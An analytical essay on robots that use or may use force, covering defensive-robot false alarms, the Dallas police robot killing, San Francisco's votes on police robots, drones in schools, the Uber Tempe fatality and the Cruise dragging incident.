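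For half the alarms to be real, the detector could misjudge only about one harmless encounter in 10,000. A second check that was also right 99% of the time would cut the 100 false alarms to about one if its mistakes were independent of the first's. But different detectors tend to be fooled by the same things, such as the jokes, theatrical skits and play-fighting that Cooney and colleagues mention. They also warn that criminals could deceive a robot's sensors to make it hurt someone or stay out of the way.

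A person could do the second check, and Cooney and colleagues think that early systems would need human control. One operator might oversee many robots and take over when one of them detected a threat. But an operator who wasn't already watching the scene would need time to understand a fight, and the robot is meant for cases in which seconds matter.

How sure a robot should be that an attack is real depends on what it is about to do. Suppose an unstopped attack does 100 units of harm, and wrestling someone to the ground does 2 and always stops an attack. If 1% of alarms are real, wrestling prevents an average of 1 unit of harm per alarm and causes 2, so it fails the condition that acting should do less harm than not acting. If half are real, it prevents an average of 50 units and still causes 2, so it easily meets the condition.

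This calculation treats harm to the attacker and harm to an innocent person alike. Suppose harm to a real attacker counts for nothing and harm to an innocent person counts five times over, which is a crude way of including liability. If p is the share of alarms that are real, wrestling is worthwhile when 100p exceeds 10(1 − p), which means more than about 9% of alarms must be real. Killing does 100 units of harm, so 100p must exceed 500(1 − p), which raises the threshold to about 83%. At that threshold, roughly one in six of the people the robot killed would be innocent. Most people would presumably find this intolerable, and they would have to either count innocent deaths far more heavily or forbid such robots to kill. Calling an operator does so little harm that it is worthwhile even when 99% of alarms are false.

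People usually have some sympathy for someone who makes a reasonable mistake. The encyclopedia describes a homeowner who hears on the news that a murderer has escaped. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell because his car has broken down, she mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. She isn't to blame, although on the responsibility account he may still defend himself against her. A manufacturer has a weaker excuse than the homeowner because its mistakes are predictable. Once it has tested the detector, it knows roughly how many innocent people its robots will seize in a year, even if it can't know which ones.

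The robots could also change how people behave. Cooney and colleagues note that violent crime rose in the United States after states expanded the right to stand one's ground, possibly because there were more confrontations. They worry that people might be slower to run from danger if they expected a robot to help. They also point out that wealthier people would be more likely to own one.

### What people find acceptable

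Cooney and colleagues surveyed people in Japan (299 valid responses) and the United States (249 valid responses). Each participant watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in which a defender stops an attack. They then rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a seven-point scale.

| Video | Defender | Attacker | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Non-lethal | Non-lethal |
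| 2 | Humanoid robot | Human | Non-lethal | Non-lethal |
| 3 | Automated car | Human | Non-lethal | Non-lethal |
| 4 | Human | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Non-lethal |
| 5 | Humanoid robot | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Non-lethal |
| 6 | Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Lethal |
| 7 | Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Pushing |
| 8 | Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Disarming |

Participants were least willing to accept defence by the car (video 3) and lethal force by the robot (video 6). They were most willing to accept a robot that responded to a lethal attack by pushing or disarming the attacker. Only the average Japanese rating of the car fell below the neutral midpoint.

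Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid doing the same thing, while Americans showed no significant preference. Americans were more accepting than Japanese participants of the car and of the robot that used lethal force, but less accepting of the robots that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker.

People seem to apply something like the philosophers' principles of necessity and proportionality. Videos 6 and 7 show the same kind of attack, and participants in both countries preferred the gentler response, which fits the principle of necessity. Videos 2 and 7 both show a humanoid pushing a man away, and the Japanese participants accepted this more readily when his attack was lethal, which fits proportionality. The American ratings of those two videos did not differ significantly.

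No video in the survey shows a human defender using lethal force, so the low rating for video 6 may reflect a dislike of robots that kill or of killing in general. No video shows a car stopping a lethal attack, either. The American sample also has weaknesses, since Cooney and colleagues discarded 58 of the 307 American responses as invalid, compared with 5 of 304 in Japan, and more than two-thirds of the Americans they recruited were men.

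Delivery robots already share pavements with people. Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments, with 80 and 100 participants, on whether and how such a robot should intervene when it encounters violence. They varied whether the violence was verbal or physical, whether a civilian or a police officer was responsible, and whether the robot was wheeled or humanoid. Participants agreed more with intervention by a human than by a robot, even though they often thought the robot would be more effective. Filming was one of their preferred strategies.

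Filming is a sensible preference because a false alarm produces only an unwanted video. But filming can still hurt the victim, who may feel more ashamed if others can watch the attack. Police violence is a harder case because the usual advice to call the police and let them take over only makes sense if they are not the attackers. Seassau and colleagues think this case needs separate study, and they want communities that often suffer violence to help design these robots.

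A company can learn from surveys like these that the public will object to a robot, but public approval cannot make it right for the robot to use force. The participants were judging what happens to other people, who still have a right not to be thrown to the ground. The videos also left out the hardest part of the problem, because viewers could see who the attacker was and the defence always worked. Since many alarms are likely to be false, a ninth video in which a humanoid tackles a man who was only wrestling with his brother would have been a better test of what people will accept.

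### Defending oneself against a robot

The man in the ninth video would have good reason to hit the robot. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) examines when American law lets people use force against robots. State laws vary, but they generally require that a person reasonably believe physical harm is imminent and respond in proportion to the threat.

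A reasonable belief can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues imagine someone walking home alone at night with a robot behind her. The robot is programmed to keep a safe distance, so it quietly matches her pace, then speeds up to pass when the pavement widens. Her fear is reasonable even though the robot is behaving reasonably, and she might be justified in striking it.

Proportionality gives a robot little protection. A person normally may not use lethal force to stop a punch, but a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so a person may be justified in destroying it to prevent a fairly minor injury. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies say publicly that a person's physical safety always comes before the robot's. The amended constitutional rule follows the same priority by forbidding a robot to defend itself when doing so poses any risk to a human.

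They also think the law should be more lenient towards people who misread a robot than towards people who misread each other. In the American case *Rowe v. United States*, a man kicked another man and then stepped back, and the court held that stepping back restored his right to defend himself when the other man came at him with a knife. People understand that someone who steps back has stopped fighting. Robots have no equivalent signal, and human signals may not work for them. In one study, people found a robot more trustworthy when it approached quickly, but a human more trustworthy when he approached slowly.

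A robot that defends others makes these misunderstandings more dangerous. An attacker who is liable to defensive force has no right to fight it off, but an innocent man seized by mistake does, and he is likely to struggle. The robot has already mistaken him for an attacker, so if it is programmed to grip harder when someone struggles, it will hurt innocent people for resisting its mistake. Passers-by may see only a machine holding a man down, and could reasonably attack it to free him.

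A designer can reduce these risks by capping the robot's force however hard the person struggles, having the robot announce what it is doing, and giving a human operator the power to release the person. The cap will let some real attackers break free, and Cooney and colleagues warn that attackers may also pretend to give up and then start again. The cap is worth having anyway if most of the robot's alarms are false. The robot can still stand between the attacker and the victim after letting go.

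## Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

Police have already used a robot to kill an attacker, although a person controlled it throughout. On 7 July 2016, during a protest in Dallas against police brutality, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers. Other officers cornered him in a building at El Centro College. When negotiations failed, they sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, and detonated the explosive near him. KFYO's *Grand jury clears Dallas police in 2016 sniper shooting* reports that no American police department had used a robot this way before.

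Police chief David Brown made the decision, and according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*, his command staff agreed to it. Brown told reporters the next morning that Johnson had exchanged fire with police and that other options would have put officers in grave danger. Johnson also claimed to have explosives.

In *Robots and ethics*, Nathan describes the Dallas robot as fully radio-controlled, with no autonomous features. He thinks using it raised no ethical problem of its own, because it only extended its operator's reach, like a very long fishing rod. In his view, the police instead had to justify their decision to kill Johnson rather than arrest him.

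### Whether the explosive was necessary

Proportionality is the easier test. Johnson had killed five people and was threatening to kill more, so killing him was not excessive if nothing less would stop him.

Necessity is harder to establish. Brown's explanation is a good reason not to send officers in to arrest Johnson, but a weaker one for rejecting other options that would have kept them at a distance, such as waiting longer or using the robot to deliver tear gas. The fishing-rod comparison doesn't address this problem, because a fishing rod would also have kept the officers out of range, and people who are out of range can try gentler methods first.

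Suppose, with invented figures, that tear gas has a 30% chance of making a gunman surrender and that anyone who carries it to him has a 20% chance of being shot. It would be hard to justify sending an officer, but a robot could deliver the gas at no risk except to itself, so the police should normally try the gas before using an explosive.

But failed attempts also take time, and they may provoke the gunman. Johnson could have come out shooting or set off the explosives he claimed to have. Some of the officers surrounding him were also in more danger than the robot's operator. So the robot made killing him less necessary only if the police could have safely contained him for longer. The records of the siege might settle that, but KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the negotiation transcripts.

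On 31 January 2018, prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers who killed the Dallas sniper. The referral did not imply suspicion, since all police shootings there must go to a grand jury, as the prosecutor noted in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Because a grand jury decides whether the evidence justifies a charge, its refusal sets no precedent on when police may kill with a robot.

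### San Francisco's two votes

Dallas police improvised, but police in San Francisco had to write down in advance how they would use their robots, because of Assembly Bill 481, a California law signed in September 2021. The law covers remotely piloted vehicles, armoured cars, tear gas and other equipment. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) sets out the conditions. A police department must get its local governing body to approve a policy for such equipment, and may not use the equipment in ways the policy doesn't cover. Before approving the policy, the governing body must find that the equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe.

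This is a necessity test, but the supervisors apply it to a whole category of equipment. They might reasonably conclude that the police need bomb robots without deciding whether less force could stop a particular gunman.

Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing the draft, tried to rule out any use of force by robots. Boing Boing's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill suspects* (2022), quoting the local news site Mission Local, reports that the police replaced his sentence with one allowing lethal force. The wording then changed twice more.

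| Stage (2022) | Rule on force by robots | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Peskin's draft | No use of force against any person | None; police removed it |
| Police draft | Deadly force only if the risk to life is imminent and outweighs any other force option | None in this form |
| 29 November | Deadly force only if alternatives have failed, or officers have evaluated them and conclude they would fail; one of three senior officials must authorise it | 8–3 |
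| 6 December | No deadly force | 8–3 for the ban, then 11–0 for the whole ordinance |
| 13 December | No deadly force | 10–1, final passage |

The police draft was badly written, since a risk to life can't outweigh a "force option". The 29 November version was much closer to the philosophers' necessity condition, but it still let officers skip gentler methods if they judged that those would fail. That is reasonable when trying them would lead to deaths, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of people under pressure.

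The San Francisco Police Department insisted that it wanted the power only for extreme cases. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), it said that trained officers controlled all its robots and that it had no plans to fit them with guns. A robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building and disable an armed person inside. The department classed such a charge as "intermediate" force unless it caused serious injury or death. This classification is odd because officers have to decide whether to use an explosive before they know what it will do.

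The first approval provoked protests and warnings about the militarisation and automation of policing, as Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022) reports. Supervisor Dean Preston, who had voted against the policy, argued that the city should be reducing police violence instead of giving officers new ways to kill. In his press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* (2022), he also questioned whether the first vote had followed the state's transparency rules.

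The supervisors took two attempts to reverse their decision on 6 December. They first voted 6–5 to delete the conditions they had added a week earlier, without adding a ban on lethal force. Read literally, that change would have restored the looser police wording. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022), they then unanimously rescinded that vote and approved the ban 8–3. Five of the eight who voted for the ban had supported lethal force the week before. The board also sent a copy of the robot policy back to committee so that the supervisors could reconsider the question.

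The ban was still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* in May 2026. The policy lists 17 remote-controlled ground robots, five of them broken. The department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects, and that nobody was injured. Locating an armed man without sending someone inside is probably the best use of a police robot, and the ban doesn't affect it.

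One drawback of the ban is that officers might have to risk their lives to stop a gunman firing at a crowd from behind a barricade when a robot could have done it. A department that wants an exception for such cases should at least commit to using the robot's gentler options first whenever there is time.

### Harm short of killing

Much of the news coverage treated San Francisco's bomb robots as if they were autonomous weapons, which use AI and are designed for war. Blanchard argues in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) that this is a mistake, because the two kinds of machine raise different social, ethical and legal issues. When a robot is remotely controlled, a person decides to use force and investigators can ask that person why, so Matthias's responsibility gap hardly arises.

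Blanchard also considers what would follow if police did adopt autonomous weapons. He thinks the debate about such weapons takes place within a "killing paradigm", which treats death as the standard harm and understands every other harm in relation to it. This suits war better than policing, where officers spend most of their time giving orders, searching people and restraining them. He wants more research on threats to other goods, such as freedom from domination. In political theory, domination usually means being subject to someone's power to interfere with you as they please, even if they never use it. A patrol robot that could seize anyone it selected might dominate a neighbourhood without injuring any residents.

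San Francisco's ban illustrates his point. Peskin's sentence would have barred robots from using any force against people. The rule that passed prohibits only deadly force, and the policy still allows robots to take part in "criminal apprehensions". A robot that pinned a suspect to the ground would not clearly violate the ban.

Blanchard's criticism has limits, because death is irreversible and a rule against killing is easier to enforce than a rule against domination. But a ban on killer robots settles only a small part of what a city's police may do with robots.

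### Pledges and state laws

In October 2022, a few weeks before the San Francisco votes, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and three other companies published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The pledge is voluntary, and the companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

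The pledge not to build armed robots would not have prevented what happened in Dallas. Northrop Grumman, which made the Remotec robot used there, did not sign it, and neither did the makers of San Francisco's robots. Such pledges also do not cover the simplest way to arm a robot, which is to put an explosive in a bomb-disposal robot's gripper.

State laws on armed police robots differ. California's Assembly Bill 481 doesn't prohibit lethal robots, so another city in the state could approve them even though San Francisco rejected them. In 2015 North Dakota barred police from arming drones with lethal weapons but still allowed less lethal ones. Blanchard distrusts this distinction between lethal and less lethal weapons, and American schools are now testing machines armed with the less lethal kind.

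### Drones against school attackers

Deltona High School in Florida began using drones designed to confront a gunman in autumn 2026. Campus Guardian Angel, the Texas company that provides them, keeps them in boxes around the school. When a staff member presses a panic button, pilots in Austin launch the nearest drones and look for the attacker through the school's cameras and the drones' own. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that the drones can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram an attacker at up to 60 mph if those fail. The company says it won't arm them with lethal weapons. In Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), a company executive says AI does not operate the drones.

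The company has a graduated plan for using force. If someone is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators first talk to him through the drone's radio. If he is already shooting, they immediately use pepper gel or fly the drone into him. The pilots in Austin are not in danger, so they can start gently, although in a school shooting a delay of a few seconds may lead to a death.

The drone weighs about two pounds, according to Geo News. If it rammed someone at 60 mph, it would carry nearly three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 mph, and a hit to the head could plausibly kill a child.

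The pilots also have to hit the right person. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds of an alert and incapacitate him within 60. Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a control room in which one person tracks the threat, another picks the best camera views, and several others talk to police and teachers. That is much better than asking one operator to understand a fight he has just started watching. But the pilots could still mistake someone else for the attacker, because Florida allows some school staff to carry guns and plainclothes police may arrive during the search. Local deputies have been training with the pilots, which should make such mistakes less likely.

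No one has used the drones in a real shooting. Supporters point to the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, where police took 77 minutes to confront and kill the gunman, and say a drone could have entered the building when officers were reluctant to. The gunman spent most of that time inside classrooms, and the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, admits that the drones can't break through doors. A gunman could also shoot them down. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told Straight Arrow News that the idea had too many variables and "a high risk of unintended consequences".

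Another difficulty is who can authorise force. San Francisco's short-lived policy would have required one of three senior police officials to authorise deadly force by a robot. Marston says that his company will ask local police for permission to use force but won't wait for it in an emergency. The pilots would presumably rely on the same right to defend others that private citizens have. That right may justify spraying a gunman during a massacre, but it is a weak basis for a permanent system in which a private company's employees, in another state, can use force on children in a school corridor. A law like Assembly Bill 481 would not clearly cover these pilots, because it regulates law enforcement agencies.

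The trials are still small. Florida provided $557,000 for three districts, and Georgia has set aside $550,000 for five schools. Police1 reports that officials told USA Today the system was not yet working in at least five participating schools. Drones were arriving in Broward County, one of the three Florida districts, before anyone had publicly settled what force they could use. The county said it had not authorised any specific capability, including pepper spray.

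## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the prosecution of its safety driver

Unlike the operator of a police robot, who steers it, the driver of a self-driving test car mostly watches. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company.

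The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its automated driving system, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes before the crash. Herzberg was crossing a road with a 45 mph speed limit, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

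### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Hard braking could have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
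| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
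| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Without that record it could not tell that she was moving, so it usually predicted she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist normally would.

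Even correct classification might not have been enough, because the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk unless it tracked them continuously. Yet Uber trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. In Lemley and Casey's terms, this looks like harm from a defect, because Uber took too little precaution against a danger it knew about.

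### Smooth driving against avoiding a collision

When the software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path, it did not brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", for emergencies that required very hard or abrupt braking. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. The car did not warn the driver that the delay had begun.

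Uber was worried about false alarms because a car that brakes hard for no reason is unpleasant to ride in and may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking may not have caused those crashes, but it was still a safety risk. For the one second of the delay, however, Uber's design gave avoiding a needless stop priority over avoiding a collision.

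The car's behavior after the delay is harder to defend. The car braked if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. In rulebook terms, the software scored every collision as 1, whatever the car's speed. Hitting Herzberg at 20 mph therefore counted as no better than hitting her at 39 mph, so the car chose the smoother option. Under Censi and colleagues' energy-based score, it would have braked as hard as it could.

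A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay would have done fairly little unless the engineers had also let the brakes come on faster. Uber let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had begun emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times higher, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph, which a pedestrian is far more likely to survive.

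The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a policy of not braking for a crash the car couldn't avoid, and had too few other safeguards.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so its results may be optimistic. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course, the car either avoided a dummy pushing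 a bicycle or slowed significantly.

In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each test car to note how the software behaved. It gave that job to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB thought that a second person might have spotted a hazard and would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez, the safety driver, spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would probably have had two to four seconds to react. When police re-created the scene at night, an officer in the car could see a colleague in dark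 clothing from 637 feet away, although video from the car makes the road look very dark.

Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data contradicted this. NHPR reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a phone on her knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that her personal phone distracted her. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury decided which account was true.

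### Seven responses to one death

| Response | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software remedy | Uber | No delay; faster and harder emergency braking; tracking that survives reclassification; Volvo's braking left on |
| Staffing | Uber | Two people per car; a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
| Suspended testing | Arizona's governor | Uber lost permission to test automated cars in the state on 26 March 2018 |
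| Road changes | City of Tempe | Rocks replaced a brick pattern that looked like a path; more signs against crossing |
| Compensation | Uber and Herzberg's family | Settlement |
| Decision on charging Uber | Yavapai County's prosecutor | No charge, March 2019 |
| Prosecution of the driver | Maricopa County's prosecutors | Guilty plea, July 2023 |

The software remedy addressed the right faults. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the system recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, it is easier for engineers to prevent a crash they already know about than to anticipate the next one. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so that result is weak evidence of how the system would perform at 45 mph.

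Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. A settlement compensates a family without the strain of a trial, but this one meant that no court ruled in the family's case on whether the car was defective or the company negligent.

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County decided whether to charge the company. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. It then returned the case to Maricopa County because the conflict of interest no longer applied.

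Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A court may reduce her felony conviction to a misdemeanour if she completes probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone.

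### The nearest human

Vasquez's lawyer was describing what Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that when control and responsibility are badly matched, human operators take the blame for accidents that were not entirely in their control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and the company behind it. *Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, cites Elish's study of accidents in aviation, the nuclear industry and autonomous vehicles.

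Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Vasquez did not choose the one-second delay, disable the Volvo's brakes or send her colleague home. People also do jobs like hers badly. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and others shows that people monitoring an automated system become complacent and are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode.

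Uber had good reason to expect its drivers to be inattentive. It had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in under a year, although supervisors seldom checked the video from inside the cars. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the company had become complacent too, removing the second person from the car because everything was going so well.

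The case for holding Vasquez responsible is still strong. She could control where she looked, even though she had no control over how the software classified Herzberg. Uber had trained her for three weeks and forbidden her to use a phone. She met Matthias's conditions of knowledge and free choice when she repeatedly looked away from the road. Complacency explains why a driver's mind wanders after an uneventful hour, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who looked down 23 times in about three minutes, especially if she was watching television. Never holding safety drivers legally responsible would also remove one incentive for them to do their job.

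But blaming Vasquez doesn't make Uber any less to blame. Endangerment seems a fairer description of what she did than homicide, because it concerns the risk she created, whereas the death also depended on other people's decisions. The same reasoning applies to Uber's managers, whose decisions created a risk every time a car left the garage. A rule clearly forbade what Vasquez did, while Arizona had hardly any rules for testing automated cars. That may explain why a prosecutor would find it easier to charge her, but it's a poor reason to think only she was at fault. When robotaxis later injured people with nobody in the driver's seat, regulators imposed sanctions on the companies.

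### Why investigators avoid blame

The NTSB does not assign fault. Its regulations describe investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages arising from an accident. Winfield and colleagues explain that the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent the next accident. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what should change. Engineers and drivers are more likely to answer honestly if no one can later use their answers to discipline or sue them.

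Looking for blame can also end an inquiry too soon. A prosecutor has to prove a charge against somebody, and may not need to find out why two radars shared a frequency. Safety investigators often use the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In Tempe, the flawed safeguards included the tracking software, the emergency braking, Volvo's own system, the driver, the missing colleague, the video checks and Arizona's oversight, and fixing almost any one of them might have saved Herzberg.

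In practice, the separation is imperfect. The NTSB relied on streaming records that the police had obtained, and its investigators attended the police visibility test. A witness who may face charges has reason to be guarded with any investigator. The published finding can also read like a verdict. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. NHPR reported the driver's failure as the "main cause". An agency that wants to avoid assigning blame might do better to list the causes without singling one out.

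### Recorders and investigators for robots

Investigators could reconstruct Herzberg's death to a tenth of a second because a test car records almost everything. They might have almost no data to work with if a care robot or a toy injured someone. Alan Winfield, who built the robot that tried to keep others out of a hole, and Marina Jirotka have proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box" modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

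The recorder would continuously store what the robot's sensors detect, the commands it sends to its motors, its battery and network status, and its software's high-level decisions, with the time and date of each. It would sit in a rugged case and overwrite old data as it filled up. A flight recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while the recorder in an ordinary car may keep as little as 30 seconds. The decisions are the most valuable part, because a record of the motors alone would show that a robot turned left but not that it had mistaken a person for a bicycle.

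Winfield and colleagues combine the recorder with a method called why-because analysis. Investigators list the relevant events, including things that should have happened but did not, and link them in a diagram. To test each link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. Several events in Tempe could pass that test, including Vasquez's distraction and the decision to switch off Volvo's braking. The method identifies causes but does not rank them, so deciding who deserves blame is a separate task.

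Their worked example is fictional. Rose, an elderly woman, falls off a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot wanders around without calling for help. The black box shows that it had been losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home. It had asked Rose for help with the connection, but she probably didn't understand the problem. Her alarm bracelet, which she had forgotten to put on, would not have worked either, because it used the same hub. A cleaner had also damaged the robot's sensors by wiping them with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required.

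The fictional investigators made six recommendations and put advice to the cleaner last. The first two were to give the robot a backup means of communication and to make it report a lost connection to an engineer. This order applies Elish's point, whereas an inquiry looking for someone to blame might have looked no further than the cleaner. But the example is an easy one because nobody in it did anything seriously wrong, and it would be harder to put advice to the driver last in the Tempe case.

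Winfield and colleagues suggest that accidents be investigated by an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. The engineer is included because outsiders may be unable to interpret the data, but this gives the manufacturer influence over an inquiry into its own product. When they wrote, no agency specialised in accidents involving robots in homes and public places, and they doubted that Britain's care and workplace regulators had the expertise. Recorders in people's homes also raise privacy concerns, since they may store a day of conversations in case someone falls.

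Their research project, RoboTIPS, planned to publish designs for two recorders, one physical and one software, and to stage three mock accidents with real robots and volunteers. By 2026, Germany and Britain had adopted parts of this approach for cars. Germany requires the holders of driverless cars to store data after accidents, and Britain has legislated for investigators of automated-vehicle incidents. Similar arrangements would also be useful for pavement robots. After the Tallinn crash in October 2026, Starship itself provided the public explanation of the faulty light sensor.

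## Cruise and Waymo: software recalls, suspended permits and fines

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. When one of its cars badly injured a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, there was no safety driver to prosecute, so regulators and prosecutors acted against the company. They punished Cruise in large part for the account it gave of the accident the next day.

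At about 9:29 pm, a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

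### Why the car moved again

Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise's software decided whether the car should pull over or stay where it was by estimating what the car had hit, which side of the car was hit, and how serious the collision was.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, explained what went wrong in a technical report that Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' investigation. Just before the impact, the car's lidar (laser sensors) could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software used this tracking data to locate the impact and wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It treated a side impact as less serious than a frontal one, so the car pulled over into the outermost lane.

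The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Car hits the woman; software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
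| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Software detects that the wheels are turning unevenly and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good |

The car stopped because of a wheel check for mechanical problems. The software never recognised that a woman was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

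Cruise's software failed differently from Uber's in Tempe, which kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. When selecting a response to a crash, Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, a cautious default for when it had not identified what the car had hit. It needed a similar default for when it had not located that person.

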